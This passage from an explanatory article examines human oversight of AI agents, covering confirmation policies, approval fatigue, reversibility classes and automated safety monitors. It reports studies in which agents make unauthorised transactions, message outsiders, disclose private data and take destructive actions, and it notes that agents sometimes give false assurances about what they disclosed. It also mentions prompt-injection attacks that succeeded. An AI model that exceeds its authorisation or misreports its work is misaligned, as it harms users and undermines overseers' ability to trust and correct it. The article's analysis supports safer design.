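OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures outcomes instead. Agents worked in simulated email, messaging, sales and other workplace applications, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records. Each model did the tasks with and without a written policy that specifies when to ask the user. The table shows how often each kind of unwanted outcome occurred:

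| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

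The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but the comparison shows how a confirmation's value depends on $p$. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about 11 unwanted outcomes per 100 tasks. For the more careful GPT-6 Astra, it prevented fewer than one, although it still made a noticeable difference to transactions. The policy didn't reduce Astra's disclosures of private data, perhaps because the model didn't classify them as actions that needed approval.

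### Do people catch the mistake when asked?

Even if an agent always asks, the user has to notice what is wrong. The $d$ in the rule is therefore a product:

$$d = q \times h$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent asks, and $h$ is the chance that the person then stops the mistake. OpenAI's results suggest that $q$ is close to 1 for payments, but human reviewers stop well below the 90% of mistakes assumed in the grinder example.

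In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. On average, they blocked 59.6% of the seven out-of-scope actions and spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

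| Action beyond the task | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since many travellers would welcome a call to the airport. Participants blocked about 68% of the other actions. They also had nothing real to lose. Still, they approved the permanent deletion as often as the travel insurance, so the word "permanently" doesn't seem to have made them more cautious than a $12 charge did.

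Letting people set rules in advance worked worse than having them decide every action. Participants in another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when the agent asked. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every action. It isn't clear why. A "never" rule would have stopped an unwanted action without relying on anyone's attention later, but few people chose it.

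Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a much larger study, suggests that attention can fall far lower. The researchers had 1,053 paid testers use the company's coding agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that makes fewer permission requests.

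These rates make a large difference to the value of checking an email before the agent sends it:

| Reviewer | Chance of stopping the mistake | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the grinder example | 90% | $3.60 |
| Yan's participants | 60% | $2.40 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | $0.68 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.20 |

In the last row, a 30-second check costs more than it saves. At about 13 cents, an eight-second check would still save more than it costs, even though it would let 19 out of 20 misdirected emails through.

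### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention as they answer more requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts. Most individual requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Even so, users evidently consider a plan for the whole task before answering, rather than approving it automatically.

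By June 2026, 62% of the same users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative permission requests to 31. A request may show a short command to run a script but not which files the script will change, so reading the request more carefully wouldn't help the user.

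In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers who use coding agents and surveyed 115. Participants mostly understood their agents through what they could see and review, and were less sure what the agents did out of view. The researchers recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may just be tired of being asked.

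It is possible for extra questions to make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly, $\ell$ is the number of requests so far, and $C$ is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$, $r$ falls to 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. In a simulation with 125 difficult actions, asking about all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the riskiest 64% let 42% through.

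This result follows from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Anthropic's testers also got worse as sessions went on, but they began at 17%, not 100%. The best number of questions for real reviewers is therefore unknown. The low starting point also means asking fewer questions may not be enough, and the questions themselves need to improve.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

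Watching an agent and interrupting it when it makes a mistake works well for restorable changes, such as an edit to the wrong file, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also points out that people often can't keep up when watching an agent in real time. Interruptions therefore can't replace confirmations for irreversible actions.

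### Does classification reduce the number of questions?

If agents asked only about actions that are hard to undo, one might expect far fewer requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this idea on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks. Under their suggested policy, an agent should handle the five classes as follows:

| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No effect | Acts |
| Restorable | Acts, then tells the user |
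| Compensable | Asks, or stays within a budget the user has approved |
| Hard to recover | Asks every time |
| Irreversible | Never acts without explicit permission |

The tested version asked about every action in the last three classes and had no budget. Once an agent had read any data, the software also treated every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination was on an approved list.

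Waghmare and Sufi applied this policy and several others to the same recordings and counted how often each would have asked the user. The table covers 1,209 runs without an attack, except for the last column, which covers 29 runs in which an attacker's hidden instructions succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action.

| When the software asks | Questions in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 |
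|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility and data exposure | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of private files | 1,903 | 29 |
| The same, without counting web visits as data exposure | 1,891 | 18 |

The classification did not reduce interruptions. It led to 1,904 questions, nine more than asking before every write. The two policies led to the same number of questions in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs. At 30 seconds per question, either policy would take about 47 seconds of a person's time per run.

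The likely reason is that few of the writes in these recordings were restorable. A policy based on reversibility avoids a question only when someone can exactly restore what the agent changed, and only 15% of the registry's tools that change anything make such changes. Only one write in the ordinary runs qualified, so saved copies removed only one question. The budget for compensable actions might have removed more, but the replay did not test it.

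The policy stopped 11 more attacks, but only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. The replay also didn't measure how users would have answered. Some of the 29 would probably have gone ahead anyway, because people often approve unwanted actions.

The classes still help determine when to ask the user and what to show them. Whether to ask also depends on $p$ and the size of the loss, which the classes leave out. To ask fewer questions, a system must estimate both. For example, it could let an agent send routine replies to known contacts but stop it before it emails a stranger.

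### Small effects that add up

A rule that skips review of small, reversible side effects can let them accumulate into a larger problem. If an agent places five orders a week, each with a 30% chance of subscribing the user to a newsletter, it will add about 78 subscriptions in a year. Together they make the inbox a nuisance, even though each was too trivial to check and skipping it was correct.

The mistake lies in applying the rule to one order at a time. Newsletters accumulate in the same inbox, so one look can find many of them. If new effects arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per week, each costs $\ell$ per week until someone removes it, and the user checks every $T$ weeks, the average weekly cost is

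$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda\,\ell\,T}{2}$$

The first term is the time spent checking. The second is the nuisance, since an effect waits half an interval on average before the user finds it. The total is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda\,\ell}}$$

If a check takes 30 seconds and the agent adds 1.5 new subscriptions a week, each a nuisance of $1 a year, the best interval between checks is about six weeks. Checking and nuisance together then cost about 17 cents a week, compared with $2.50 for checking after each of the week's five orders. Neither figure includes the time needed to unsubscribe, because it is the same either way.

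This calculation works for effects that build up steadily and stay reversible. Deleted files are only recoverable for a limited time, so if the trash keeps them for 30 days, the user has to check it more often than every 30 days, even if the formula gives a longer interval.

Small actions can also do much more harm together than separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. An agent may be allowed to read a contract and to email a supplier, yet do harm by emailing the contract to that supplier. Reading the contract changes nothing, and the email looks routine to anyone who sees only the recipient's name. Waghmare and Sufi's tracking of data exposure addresses this combination. For others, such as refundable bookings that together use up a card's credit limit, the reviewer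 needs a running total.

### Ways to make review cheaper

Instead of checking more often, a user or developer can change the conditions so that a late or careless check does less harm.

**Delayed sending** gives the user time to check after the agent has finished. If the mail program holds the agent's messages until the evening, the user can read them all together and delete the wrong ones before anyone receives them. A message is restorable while it waits. The delay doesn't suit urgent replies. Web forms usually have no outbox, so delayed sending wouldn't have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

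**Saved copies** do the same for private files, as long as the software confirms that the copy exists and doesn't overwrite later work when restoring it. They are safer than asking the agent to undo its own changes. In OpenAI's tests on long and difficult coding tasks, GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work 57% of the time and perfectly reverted its own changes only 52% of the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4.

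**Spending-limited cards** cap $L_{\text{late}}$. If the card for the grinder order allows only $15 more than the price of the grinder, the shop can charge one membership fee instead of 12. The value of checking for the trial then falls from $16.20 to $1.35. The user should still cancel, because a declined payment doesn't necessarily end the contract, and the shop may claim the user owes the money.

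**Expiring permissions** limit effects that could otherwise surface years later. If a site's permission to send notifications or an app's access to the calendar ends after a day, nobody has to remember to revoke it. But the app can keep whatever it read during that day.

**A list of changes** shows the user where to look, which raises $d$ and lowers $c$. For the grinder order, it would include the saved card, the trial with its renewal date and price, and a link to the page that cancels each one. The software should compile the list from its own records where it can, because agents sometimes give false assurances about what they disclosed. It also has to record the form as the agent submits it, so that the list includes boxes that were already ticked.

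**Automatic review** replaces many of the questions to the user. Anthropic's coding agent now sends each action to a separate model that blocks those it considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed only six that a person had rejected. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with automatic review contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The results also come from programming, where the model can read the exact command. It has much less information about the effect of a click on "Place order".

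An automatic check that passes only difficult cases to a person still depends on that person's judgment. In Yan's study, a third group answered questions only about the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the task. They approved 46% of the seven, no better than the group that judged every action.

### Review by class

The table applies the rule to the main combinations of reversibility, visibility and latency. Skipping a recommended check before the action can still be justified if the expected loss is small.

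| Class of side effect | When to check | Where to look | How thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable and visible, such as an extra item in the cart | With the outcome check | The final screen | A glance |
| Restorable and hidden, such as a notification permission | Every few weeks, for several tasks together | Browser permissions, mailing preferences, connected apps | Scan the list for unfamiliar entries |
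| Restorable until a deadline, such as a file in the trash | After the task, or at least several days before the deadline | The trash or version history | Look for anything that exists nowhere else |
| Compensable and immediate, such as a refundable booking | Before the action if it exceeds a set budget, otherwise the same day | The order and its cancellation terms | Check the price, the date and the refund deadline |
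| Compensable and delayed, such as a membership trial | The same day, and again before cancellation or refunds close | The membership page, then the card statement | Note the renewal date and set a reminder |
| Triggered by a later event, such as the theft of a saved card | The same day | The payment-methods page | Remove whatever the user doesn't need |
| Hard to recover, such as a closed account | Before the action | The confirmation request | Check the target and who could restore it |
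| Irreversible with a serious loss, such as a private email | Before the action, early in the session if possible | The full draft, with its recipients and attachments | Read everything |
| Irreversible with a trivial loss, such as a typo in a message | No separate check | None | None |
| Unknown | Before the action if the worst plausible loss is large | The page or tool description, and any backup | Find out whether an undo exists, and test it on a copy if possible |
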